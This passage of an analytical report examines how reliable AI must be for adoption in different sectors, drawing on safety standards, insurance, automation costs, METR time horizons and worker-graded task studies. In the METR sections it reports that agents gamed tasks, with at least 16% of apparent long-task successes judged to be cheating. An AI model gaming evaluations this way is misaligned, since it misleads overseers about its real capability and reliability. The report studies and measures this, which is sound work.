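| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
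| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

The per-demand column applies to equipment such as an emergency shutdown system, which, according to the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, is needed no more than once a year. The per-hour column applies to equipment that is needed more often or runs continuously. The standard doesn't assign a level to each industry. The guidance in IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) offers several ways to choose one, depending on the sector and the circumstances. US rules for medical devices also get stricter with risk, across three classes, but they set no general failure rate for diagnostic systems to meet.

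These figures are not success rates per task, and converting them requires knowing how often the system acts. A limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours allows one in a billion decisions to fail catastrophically if the system makes one decision an hour, but only one in 3.6 trillion if it makes one every second. A failure rate per demand can make a system sound worse than it is. A shutdown system that fails one time in ten will fail only about once a decade if the plant needs it once a year.

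The limits also count only dangerous failures, and they apply to a whole safety function, which may include backups. The FAA doesn't allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, so designers normally combine several parts. Two independent parts that each fail about once in 30,000 hours would fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Two copies of the same AI model wouldn't achieve this, because they would tend to make the same mistakes.

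A more basic problem is that the SIL figures cover random hardware failures, such as a worn-out relay. According to itemis, faults in software or in the specification have no meaningful probability, so the standard sets rules for the development process instead. The FAA takes a similar approach when a system is too complex to test exhaustively, and says that meeting the numbers may not be enough for approval. Testing couldn't verify those numbers anyway, since a thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 114 years to log a billion hours. An AI system could have an excellent record and still not qualify, because nobody can show how it will behave in conditions it hasn't met.

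Formal standards give some support to the idea of successive waves. The FAA's successive limits differ by a factor of 100 and adjacent SIL bands by a factor of 10, so the reliability bars in these sectors rise in steps. But if approval depends mainly on the development process, deployment dates will follow the work of regulators and engineers more closely than any trend in success rates.

### Liability and insurance

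Most office work has no such standard, and there the law affects the bar mainly through the cost of a failure. The AI Central newsletter article *The coverage gap* describes two false statements by AI. Air Canada had to honour a discount that its chatbot had invented for a bereaved passenger. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is seeking more than $110 million from Google because an AI summary in its search results wrongly said that the state's attorney general had sued the company. If the claim succeeds, the cost of a false statement will have ranged from the price of a discount to more than $110 million. If a firm's estimate of *L* could be off by a factor of a thousand, its reliability bar could be off by three nines.

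Insurance would normally turn this uncertainty into a known premium. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a 2026 Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times, describes insurers that are still deciding how to do this. The insurance broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is "silent", meaning that policies neither include nor exclude it. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in 2026 and is considering others for AI agents. One of its forms removes liability cover for injury, property damage and defamation arising from generative AI, while a narrower one keeps cover for physical harm.

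The exclusions haven't yet removed most cover. Jones Day's *"A-Eye" On Coverage* (2026), written by lawyers who advise policyholders, argues that many existing policies pay for losses caused by AI. AIG, one of the large insurers that asked regulators to let them exclude AI claims, said it had "no plans to implement" the exclusions, according to AI Central. But National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* expects similar wording to spread to other policies, including those covering company directors and professional mistakes. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, called exclusions a "backward step" and said it would advise clients to look for another insurer.

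Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI. The Hindustan Times reports that Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, and that insurers often decide whether to offer AI policies by simulating how often a system errs. These insurers in effect set a reliability bar, and could refuse cover or charge more to firms whose systems fall below it.

Insurers also worry about many customers' AI systems failing at once, a risk that a success rate doesn't measure. Suppose 10,000 insured firms each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious AI failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, the insurer pays about ten claims a year. If the firms all use the same model and all fail together, the insurer pays nothing in most years and 10,000 claims in about one year in a thousand. The average is the same, but the second pattern could bankrupt the insurer. An Aon executive quoted by AI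 Central thought the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous claims from a fault in a widely used model.

Insurance could push adoption towards a single date. Many US insurers use the same policy forms, so if they agreed on how to cover AI, firms in many sectors could become willing to use it within a year or two of each other. So far insurers disagree, and the effect may well differ by type of policy.

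### Human error and double standards

When failures are expensive, the break-even bar is close to the human success rate, so it matters how often people fail. METR mentions human failure rates of up to 1 in 100, but only for trivial tasks. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead measured the accuracy required for visual tasks such as inspecting products and reading scans. It surveyed people who knew each job about the worst error rate a worker could have and still count as qualified. Their answers implied an average minimum accuracy of 92%, or just over one nine, though about 40% of the tasks required more than 95%.

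These are the error rates people say they would tolerate, and actual rates could be much lower. Svanberg and colleagues also warn that respondents may have had only a vague idea of accuracy, or may have counted mistakes from other parts of the job. Even so, the answers suggest many employers would accept a reliability bar far below aviation's if they judged machines as they judge staff.

Some insurance policies already treat AI errors differently from human ones. A firm whose policy excludes generative AI might be covered for a defamatory statement written by an employee but not for the same statement from a chatbot. The chatbot's error would then cost the firm more, so the reliability bar is higher for the chatbot than for the employee. This double standard is in the contract and doesn't show that customers or managers are less forgiving of machines.

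Bars can also move with experience. The FAA accepts a good service record on comparable aircraft as evidence that equipment works properly, so early users can make approval easier for later ones. Experience can also raise a bar. A National Law Review article compares the AI exclusions with the way insurers came to treat cyber risk. A decade ago, according to the article, a firm hit by a cyberattack would most likely have claimed on its general liability policy. A forecast that keeps every bar fixed for ten years is probably wrong, but it is hard to know whether it is too optimistic or too pessimistic.

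### What it costs to reach the bar

A system could be reliable enough for a task and still not be worth building. Svanberg and colleagues tested this for computer vision, software that interprets images. They identified 414 visual tasks in US businesses, estimated what a system accurate enough for each task would cost over five years, and compared that with what employers paid people to do the work.

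Building a system cost $1.77 million in engineering, and maintaining it cost another $243,000 a year, before data and computing. Yearly retraining was also assumed, because accuracy falls as conditions change. Checking ingredients makes up about 6% of a baker's work, so a bakery with five bakers would save only $14,000 a year by automating it. At 2022 wages, automation made financial sense for 23% of the pay that went to visual tasks. Even with free data and computing and minimal engineering, the share rose only to 49%.

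In the study's cost formula, halving the error rate takes about 320 times as much training data, and cutting it tenfold, which adds a nine of reliability, takes roughly 200 million times as much. No firm could add a nine that way, so large gains in reliability would have to come from better general models or new methods. The formula is least certain at the highest accuracies, because the data behind it included no system more than 95% accurate.

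Scale mattered more than any other factor the researchers examined. A firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its visual work, but a single system serving the whole economy would be worthwhile for tasks that make up 88% of the pay for such work. Svanberg and colleagues doubted that suppliers would reach this scale soon, because firms guard their data, sales are slow, and a system that finds broken bones may not find tumours.

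The projected pace of automation was gradual. If the cost of a system halved every year, half of visual work would be worth automating by 2026, but people would still be cheaper for some tasks in 2042. If costs fell by 10% a year, less than half would be worth automating by 2042. The value of the labour that one system can replace ranges from less than $1,000 to more than $100 million, so each tenfold fall in cost makes only some of the remaining work worth automating.

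Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, in which some of the same researchers summarise the study, blames the "last mile", the costly work of adapting a general model to each firm. They expect a disruptive phase, as firms automate the tasks that are already profitable to automate, then a slower one that depends on falling costs and shared services. This resembles a single adoption wave with a long tail, and firm size shapes it as much as the required reliability does.

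### Whether firms will pay for the last nines

The 2024 study examined only whether a system could replace a person on a task. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) models firms that choose how accurate a system to buy and keep people for the work it can't handle. Each gain in accuracy saves labour but costs more than the last, so a firm stops when the next gain would cost more than it saves. For many tasks, that point comes well before full automation. The paper estimates that individual firms would find it worthwhile to automate work that accounts for about 11% of the pay for visual tasks, mostly by automating part of a task.

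On this view, near-perfect reliability might be possible everywhere and still not be worth buying in many firms, so human work would continue after the date AI reached it. This result depends heavily on whether each firm pays for its own system. When Li and colleagues let all firms share one service, the best choice moved towards more accurate systems that did most of each task they took on. Language models are closer to this case, since a developer can pay for an extra nine of reliability once and sell it to millions of customers. Some work would still be needed to adapt the models to each firm's documents and procedures.

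In a November Fortune article, *We lead MIT’s FutureTech program on the economics of AI*, Damian Saccocio and Thompson (2026) extend the argument to language models. They accept that a model sold by usage removes much of the fixed cost that kept the bakery from automating. But firms still have to find out where they can trust the model and pay people to review its other work, and moving from "usually right" to "reliably right" is often the most expensive step. They expect AI to become cheaper than people "task by task and firm by firm", which would look more like a smooth curve than a set of waves.

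Saccocio and Thompson rightly count review and correction as part of the price, but they don't discuss uncaught failures. On the $50 task where each error costs $1 million, errors by a free AI that succeeded 99.9% of the time would still cost the firm an average of $1,000 per task.

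## Controlled tests of AI agents

How soon AI becomes reliable enough for a sector depends on how reliable it is now and how fast it is improving. The best-known measurements of both come from METR, which times people on a set of tasks and tests AI agents on the same tasks.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced its method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and posts new results in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. Where it has no reliable times, it mostly uses expert estimates.

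An AI agent then attempts each task six times. A program scores the attempts, and reviewers look for successes that the agent got by cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve in which the log-odds of success fall steadily as tasks get longer:

log-odds of success = *β* × log₂(*h*/*t*)

Here *t* is the task length, *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* is the slope. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve reaches 80%.

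The average slope in METR's 2025 comparison of different kinds of work was about 0.6, which means that each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by about 1.8. At that slope, an agent with a two-hour horizon would succeed on 35% of four-hour tasks, 65% of one-hour tasks and 86% of 15-minute tasks.

A two-hour horizon measures how hard the tasks are, based on how long they take people, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. The people METR timed knew nothing about the projects in advance, so their times are closer to a new hire's than to an experienced employee's.

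### Where the horizons stand

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the values in METR's data file on 6 October 2026, with 95% confidence intervals. The last column is the 50% horizon divided by the 80% horizon.

| Model and release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Nov 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2, Dec 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) | 5.4 |
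| Claude Opus 4.6, Feb 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Feb 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4, Mar 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early), Apr 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) | 5.6 |

A slope of 0.6 implies that a model's 50% horizon is about five times its 80% horizon, and most of the models are close to that ratio. Claude Opus 4.6 is the exception. Its 50% horizon is nearly twice as long as Gemini 3.1 Pro's, but its 80% horizon is shorter. The intervals overlap too much to be sure of either ranking, but the 50% horizon is a poor basis for choosing a model when a firm needs dependable work.

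In January 2026, METR estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. In March, METR corrected an error, which changed its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 to 129 days. At that pace and a slope of 0.6, each extra nine of reliability on a given task takes about 16 months, and going from 50% to 98% takes a little over two years.

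The doubling time is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between testers would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler couldn't check whether METR had given harder tasks to better testers, which could change the doubling time too.

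In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. But models did worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR had models design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

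If that gap lasts, AI will take over work with checkable answers well before work that depends on judgement, even where employers demand the same reliability for both. The gap probably exists because developers train models on problems that a program can mark, and marking is much harder to automate for a task like choosing a research direction.

### Other kinds of work

METR's main results cover software and research tasks. For its 2025 comparison, it estimated horizons in other fields from published benchmark scores and Tesla's self-driving data. Models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes in software, science questions and mathematics contests, doubling every two to six months. For computer use that requires reading and clicking on a screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar pace. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software doubled only about every 20 months.

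Differences like these would spread out adoption even if every sector had the same reliability bar. A horizon 50 times shorter is 5.6 doublings behind, or about two years at one doubling every four months. A field whose horizon doubles every 20 months falls further behind each year, so a higher bar means a longer gap between its adoption date and the others.

METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential. However, benchmarks mostly cover tasks that AI is fairly good at and that are easy to score. They barely test the main skills of managers and nurses, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. METR also had data on only a few fields with short horizons, so it couldn't tell whether they tend to catch up or stay behind.

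### Why the tests cannot measure 99%

An AI agent with a long 50% horizon may still be too unreliable for a firm to hand over some shorter tasks. In a note on the limits of its method, METR explains that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because errors are costly and hard to spot. With a slope of 0.6, the 98% horizon is about a ninetieth of the 50% horizon. For the early Claude Mythos Preview, that would be about 12 minutes instead of 17 hours.

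This figure is an extrapolation, since METR doesn't have enough tasks to measure such high success rates. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths. Even 300 would give only a rough check, because an agent that fails 1% of the time would pass 300 independent tasks in a row about 5% of the time. METR has only 228 tasks, and running each one more often wouldn't help much, because they might not include the task that an agent would fail in a real job.

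Long tasks are especially scarce. Only 31 of the 228 take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those, so the durations of the other 26 are estimates. Five tasks take 16 hours or more, and METR warns that it can't measure longer horizons reliably with this suite.

Faulty tasks matter more as agents improve. When METR revised its original 170 tasks in January 2026, it removed 15 and updated 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was wrong or agents could easily cheat. A few bad tasks barely affect a 50% horizon, but if 2% of tasks are impossible to pass, even a perfect agent scores 98%, and METR would estimate every model's 99% horizon as zero.

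Cheating, by contrast, makes agents look more reliable than they are. Metavert reports that METR reviewed the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the 50% horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust.

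The curve is also a problem because it has only two parameters, the horizon and the slope, so it can't fit the easy and hard ends of the suite separately. If a model gets better at very long tasks, the whole curve may flatten, which lowers the estimated success rate on short tasks even if the model does them as well as before. METR's note recommends a more flexible curve for anyone with enough tasks to fit one.

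Extending the fitted curves to 99% would give fragile results. Gemini 3.1 Pro would have a 99% horizon of about three minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 one of about 19 seconds, although Opus has the longer 50% horizon. METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow about as fast as the ones it measures. The similarity of the 50% and 80% trends makes this plausible, but both come from the same curve, and METR warns in its note that they aren't independent estimates.

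### Measuring AI against people

People also fail more often on longer tasks, so a fixed success rate may be the wrong standard for long ones. An alternative is to measure the longest task length at which an agent is still more reliable than METR's human testers. AI progress looks much faster on this measure, and AI could overtake people on tasks of every length at about the same time.

Write each success curve as log-odds = *a* − *b* × log₂(*t*), with *t* in minutes. The human results give an *a* of 2.55 and a *b* of 0.39, while GPT-5's are about 4.1 and 0.58. GPT-5 is therefore better on short tasks, but its success rate falls faster. The curves cross where

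log₂(*t*) = (*a* for AI − *a* for people) / (*b* for AI − *b* for people),

which is at about four and a half hours for GPT-5. Its 50% horizon in the same data was only 2.3 hours.

This human-relative horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every seven months over the same period. The human-relative horizon becomes infinite if an agent's success rate falls no faster than people's as tasks get longer. The bottom of the fraction then reaches zero and the curves never cross, so an agent that is better than people on short tasks is better on tasks of every length. Extrapolating the trend put this point at around the middle of 2026.

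Claude Opus 4.5 seemed to reach that point early, with a slope of 0.40, almost the same as people's, and a human-relative horizon of 444 billion minutes, or about 845,000 years. The analyst who proposed the measure cautioned against taking that number literally. At that length, the model's curve and the human curve both predict fewer than one success in 100,000 attempts.

The analyst also tested how much the result depends on the human testers' performance. On METR's curve, people succeed at 22% of 16-hour tasks, but METR says that testers often failed for reasons that wouldn't apply to AI. If better-motivated people could do half of those tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 would drop from 444 billion minutes to 35.9 minutes. The date at which AI overtakes people would move much less, to around the end of 2026, or into 2027 if people performed even better.

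More data from METR had a similar effect. The values in the table above come from a larger set of tasks and corrected code, and they imply a slope of 0.54 for Claude Opus 4.5. Its horizon against the original human curve would then be about 100 hours instead of 845,000 years. For two models released in the same month, the same rough calculation gives about 49 hours (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and trillions of years (Claude Opus 4.6). This measure is too unstable to show whether the decisive year is 2026, 2027 or later.

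Even so, all six models in the table outperform METR's testers on tasks of up to two days, so AI may well have overtaken these particular people on this kind of task. That isn't enough for most employers, because the human curve implies a success rate of about 28% on eight-hour tasks, and no firm would keep an engineer who finished so few. Employers would compare AI with experienced staff working on familiar projects, who are presumably far more reliable.

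### Exponential or S-shaped growth

AI seems to be catching up with people ever faster on the human-relative measure. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) argues that progress may instead be starting to level off. The paper fits an S-shaped curve to METR's time horizons and finds that growth has already passed its fastest point.

METR rejects S-shaped curves because it has seen no sign of a slowdown. It adds that the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so tiny changes in the data can hugely change the estimated ceiling. This is a good reason to distrust any particular estimate, but it also means METR's data can't rule out a ceiling.

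Results from newer models have so far supported METR's view. The 50% horizon rose from 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to 17.4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview five months later, a doubling time of less than three months. METR cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, but even the lower end of the confidence interval for Mythos Preview is above the estimate for Opus 4.5.

Some of the earlier growth may have been easier than it looked. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve and found that, for tasks that took people between 2 and 30 minutes, the time taken barely predicted how hard a task was for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

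The best models crossed that easy stretch between 2023 and early 2025, so it may explain part of the apparent acceleration in 2024, but it can't explain the growth since then. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, at one hour and that of Claude Opus 4.6, released a year later, at 12 hours. Fithian's result also makes it harder to convert time horizons into nines of reliability, because doubling the horizon within the easy stretch adds very little reliability.

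Evidence from inside AI companies is mixed. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes an 11-week METR investigation published in November 2026. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, mainly its use as a research assistant. If each generation of models speeds up work on the next, growth could be faster than exponential for some time.

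Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* examines OpenAI's data on real research tasks inside the company. The length of task that OpenAI's AI completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend predicts. Naam attributes the difference to the messiness of real work, which automatically scored benchmarks leave out. The data cover only four months at one company, but Naam's comparison uses actual work and a higher success rate than METR's headline figure, so it is closer to what an employer needs to know.

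A ceiling on the horizon would also limit reliability on short tasks. With a slope of 0.6, if the 50% horizon levelled off at 64 hours, the success rate on one-hour tasks would never exceed about 97%. This would mainly hold back sectors that require high reliability.

If growth is faster than exponential instead, the highest bars are reached much sooner. METR's note gives an example from the forecasting model of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues. One setting in the model controls how much harder or easier each successive doubling becomes, and changing it can move the forecast for the first fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050. METR adds that there is little data for choosing this setting.

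### Consistency, robustness and self-knowledge

A time horizon does not measure how consistently an agent succeeds at a given task. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Rabanser's Princeton team studied this aspect of reliability in 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web and combining it with data from a file. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where an agent can change bookings and issue refunds.

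Each agent did every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made tools fail 20% of the time. After each task, they had the agent rate its own confidence. They then computed twelve metrics in four groups.

| Group | What the metrics cover | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (4) | Same outcome, same kinds of action, same order of actions, similar cost | Low for outcomes in all models |
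| Robustness (3) | Tool failures, changed formats, reworded instructions | High for the first two, uneven for rewording |
| Predictability (3) | Calibration, discrimination, and a score that combines them | Calibration much better, discrimination mixed |
| Safety (2) | How often agents break rules, and how serious it is | Fewer violations in the newest models |

The overall reliability score, which averages the first three groups, rose only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy improved much more. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, perhaps because customer service is more regular than open-ended research. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than others, but again their accuracy had improved more than their reliability.

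Firms can deploy AI with partial supervision sooner if models can tell which of their answers are wrong, an ability called discrimination. Newer models are better calibrated, meaning they estimate their overall success rate more accurately, but on GAIA their discrimination has not noticeably improved, and some of the latest models are worse at it. A firm with work like GAIA's tasks would still have to check nearly every answer, while one with work like τ-bench's could increasingly send only the doubtful cases to a person.

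The evidence has limits. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the remaining 26, and each task accounts for almost four percentage points of the airline score. They ran each benchmark with just one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, and another might give different results. A language model judged the safety violations. They also turned off random variation in the models' answers where they could, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than these results suggest.

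An agent that fails every task every time gets a perfect consistency score, because its results never vary. Smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency, which the researchers attribute to larger models having more ways to solve a problem. Smaller models may also score well because they fail the hard tasks every time.

In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues answer the objection that reliability will follow from capability. They accept that an agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent and can be perfectly calibrated by always stating full confidence. But they reply that today's agents are far from perfect, and that researchers keep making harder benchmarks as models improve. Until agents are perfect, two with the same accuracy can differ in how predictably they fail.

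The objection is stronger than this reply suggests for sectors that require high reliability. An agent that averages 90% can score anywhere from 0.64 to 1 for consistency, but one that averages 99.9% can't score below 0.996, so it has hardly any inconsistency left to fix. Consistency matters most when average success is between about 50% and 99%, where it determines which tasks a firm can hand over early.

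High accuracy on a benchmark doesn't guarantee robustness. An agent could succeed 99.9% of the time on the benchmark's own wording but far less often when customers phrase the same requests differently. Firms with standardised inputs, such as invoices from a single system, could then rely on the benchmark figure, while firms that deal directly with the public would have to wait longer.

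## Workers' judgements of AI output on real tasks

A program can mark most of METR's tasks, but people have to judge work such as a lesson plan or a letter to an angry customer. For most office work, an AI answer succeeds if someone who knows the job would accept it. The MIT FutureTech study applies this standard across nearly every US occupation.

### How the workers graded the answers

Mertens and colleagues started from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's list of the tasks in each occupation. They had GPT-4 pick out the tasks on which a language model could save workers more than 10% of their time, which left 11,768 of 18,786. GPT-5 then wrote examples of these tasks, each about 150 words long and containing all the information needed to answer. One five-minute task is to write out three bills with the right discounts and taxes after a restaurant's payment system fails. In a week-long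 example, a training specialist designs a nine-month programme for future managers.

The researchers tested 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. They recruited US workers with at least six months' experience in the occupation through Prolific, a paid-survey website. Each worker first confirmed that an example was realistic, then graded answers from five models on a scale of 1 to 9. The researchers didn't tell the workers that AI had written the answers. They threw out and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected, for reasons such as failed attention checks and contradictory replies. The final data set has more than 60,000 grades for 6,648 tasks.

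| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Not useful without substantial rework |
| 4–6 | Useful after editing |
| 7 | Minimally sufficient without edits |
| 8 | As good as an average worker's, without edits |
| 9 | Better than an average worker's, without edits |

In the main results, a grade of 7 or more counts as a success. One bad answer to the restaurant task charged two groups of guests $6 each for half a plate of calamari, instead of $3 each.

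By this standard, 60% of answers succeeded, with rates ranging from 49.8% in law to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair. The 69.0% figure covers only the parts of a repair job that a model can do in text, not the repairs themselves. When answers had to match an average worker's, 49.7% succeeded overall.

The study couldn't measure consistency because each worker saw only one answer per model. Mertens told Murray that the success rates don't mean firms can or should automate the same share of tasks today.

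### Why length matters so little

The study fits a curve much like METR's:

log-odds of success = *α* + *β* × log₁₀(*T*)

Here *T* is the number of minutes a person would need. Across all models, *α* is 1.02 and the slope *β* is −0.27. The curve gives a success rate of 73% on one-minute tasks, 63% on one-hour tasks and 57% on ten-hour tasks.

When Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to METR's data, they got a slope of −1.08. Making a task ten times longer would cut a 60% success rate to 34% on that curve, but only to 53% on the curve from their own data. METR's curves for single models are steeper, at about −2 on this scale, perhaps because pooling strong and weak models flattens the curve.

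A flat slope means a firm gains little reliability by giving AI shorter tasks. Once success is above 90%, cutting a task to a tenth of its length adds about half a nine of reliability at the slope of −1.08 from METR's data, but only about an eighth of a nine at the MIT slope.

The study offers one interpretation of the slope, based on how many steps depend on earlier ones. Suppose a task has *N* critical steps, and a fatal mistake on any of them ruins the answer. *N* grows as *T* to the power *γ*, where *T* is the task's length. The number of steps a model completes before its first fatal mistake varies, with a spread of *σ* on a logarithmic scale. The slope is then −*γ*/*σ*.

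On this reading, the curve is flat if long tasks don't have many more dependent steps than short ones. Suppose *σ* were the same in both data sets, and the number of dependent steps in METR's tasks grew in proportion to their length. In the MIT data, a task ten times as long would then have only about 1.8 times as many dependent steps. But a large *σ* would also flatten the curve, and the grades alone aren't enough to distinguish these two explanations. Mertens and colleagues say their results don't depend on this interpretation.

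The slope also varies by type of work. It is −0.39 in personal care, −0.34 in architecture and engineering, and −0.14 in office support. In half of the 22 job families, it is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

### Is the flat slope real?

Some of METR's tasks take people only seconds, and AI almost always succeeds on these, which could make METR's curve steeper. When Mertens and colleagues removed the shortest tasks, the slope barely changed, from −1.08 to −0.99.

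Errors in the workers' time estimates could also flatten the curve by blurring the relationship between task length and success. Mertens and colleagues simulated this by starting from METR's slope and adding random errors to the task lengths. The slope flattened to −0.27 only when the typical estimate was wrong by a factor of 5.5, which they consider implausible. They accept that smaller errors may have flattened the curve somewhat.

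The MIT researchers think METR's curve is steeper most likely because METR's tasks tend to have definite answers, such as finding a bug, while theirs are more open-ended and draw on a wider mix of skills. The field seems to matter less. In the MIT data, computing and mathematical jobs have a slope of −0.29, close to the average, even though METR's steep curve comes mostly from software tasks. This suggests that the type of output matters more, since METR's agents have to deliver something that works, while the models in the MIT study only had to write an answer.

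The researchers also told the models to keep their answers under 700 words. They argue that the limit can't explain the flat slope, because it should hurt AI most on long tasks, and 84% of answers were under 600 words. But the argument assumes workers expected a complete product. If a worker accepted a 700-word outline of a programme that would take a week to design, the AI skipped most of the steps where a real attempt could fail.

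The tasks also didn't require models to find missing information, work with files or software, or go back and forth with a client. An employer's success rate could be much lower than the study's, especially on long projects. But the models had no tools, and an agent that could run a calculation might have got the restaurant bills right more often.

### From 60% to near-perfect

Mertens and colleagues measured progress using only the best models of each quarter from mid-2024 to the third quarter of 2025. The log-odds of success rose by about 0.41 a year, regardless of task length. By contrast, larger models were better than smaller ones mainly on short tasks.

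This pace implies that the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. That range applies only to success rates like those in the data, because the same rise in log-odds removes a larger share of failures when success is higher. Above 90% success, failures would halve about every 1.7 years, and each additional nine of reliability would take about 5.6 years. The same calculation from METR's time horizons gave 16 months.

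Differences between types of work are small by comparison. At 0.41 a year, a task ten times longer would reach any given success rate about nine months later, and legal tasks would trail maintenance tasks by about two years. If this trend is right, when a sector can deploy AI depends mainly on how many nines of reliability it requires (99% is two nines, 99.9% is three). Sectors whose requirements differ by one nine would then adopt AI in distinct waves, unless adoption lags vary by several years.

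Extending the trend to 2030 gives success rates on most of the tasks of 88% to 97% at minimally sufficient quality, 85% to 96% at average-worker quality and 78% to 91% at superior quality, depending on task length. The study projects near-perfect success at average-worker quality by 2035, but "near-perfect" here means only close to 100%. If the log-odds rose by about 0.41 a year at that standard too, the range in 2035 would be about 98% to 99.5%. That is roughly two nines, which is enough for many offices but far below the levels in safety standards.

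An earlier version of the study, from March 2026, used about 17,000 grades and projected success rates of 80% to 95% by 2029. The July projection looks higher mainly because it runs a year further. Its equivalent for 2029 is about 83% to 96%. The estimated doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete changed more, falling from 3.8 months to 2.7, although failure rates were falling only slightly faster than in the March version. Because success rates vary little with task length, a small rise in success corresponds to a huge increase in feasible length, which makes the doubling time unstable. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by success rates.

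They call their projection an upper bound on speed because it assumes progress continues at its recent pace. Developers have already increased the computing power behind the best models by several orders of magnitude, and further increases may become too expensive. Better algorithms may be arriving more slowly, and chips are getting closer to physical limits. These are good reasons to expect a slowdown, but METR's investigation at Anthropic found that AI was already speeding up the company's own research, which could push success rates above the projection.

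The projection also depends on the shape of the curve. In mid-2024, the best models had predicted success rates of 44% to 67% on nearly all the tasks, so the data provide little evidence about what happens above 90%. Mertens and colleagues repeated the projection with a different curve, the complementary log-log, and got similar results for 2030. This is only a weak test, since both curves assume that failures keep shrinking by a constant proportion each year once they are rare, and neither allows for a ceiling on success rates. The curves also diverge later. If they rise equally fast at a success rate of 60%, adding a nine of reliability takes about seven years on the complementary log-log curve, compared with 5.6 on the original.

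### When graders disagree

Only one worker graded each set of answers, so the study doesn't show how often a second worker would have agreed. Some disagreement matters little when the success rate is 60%, but near 100% it can obscure the few failures that remain.

Suppose graders wrongly reject 5% of good answers and wrongly accept 20% of bad ones. These rates are invented, but they show the problem.

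| True success rate | Measured success rate |
|---|---|
| 60% | 65% |
| 90% | 87.5% |
| 99% | 94.3% |
| 99.9% | 94.9% |
| 100% | 95% |

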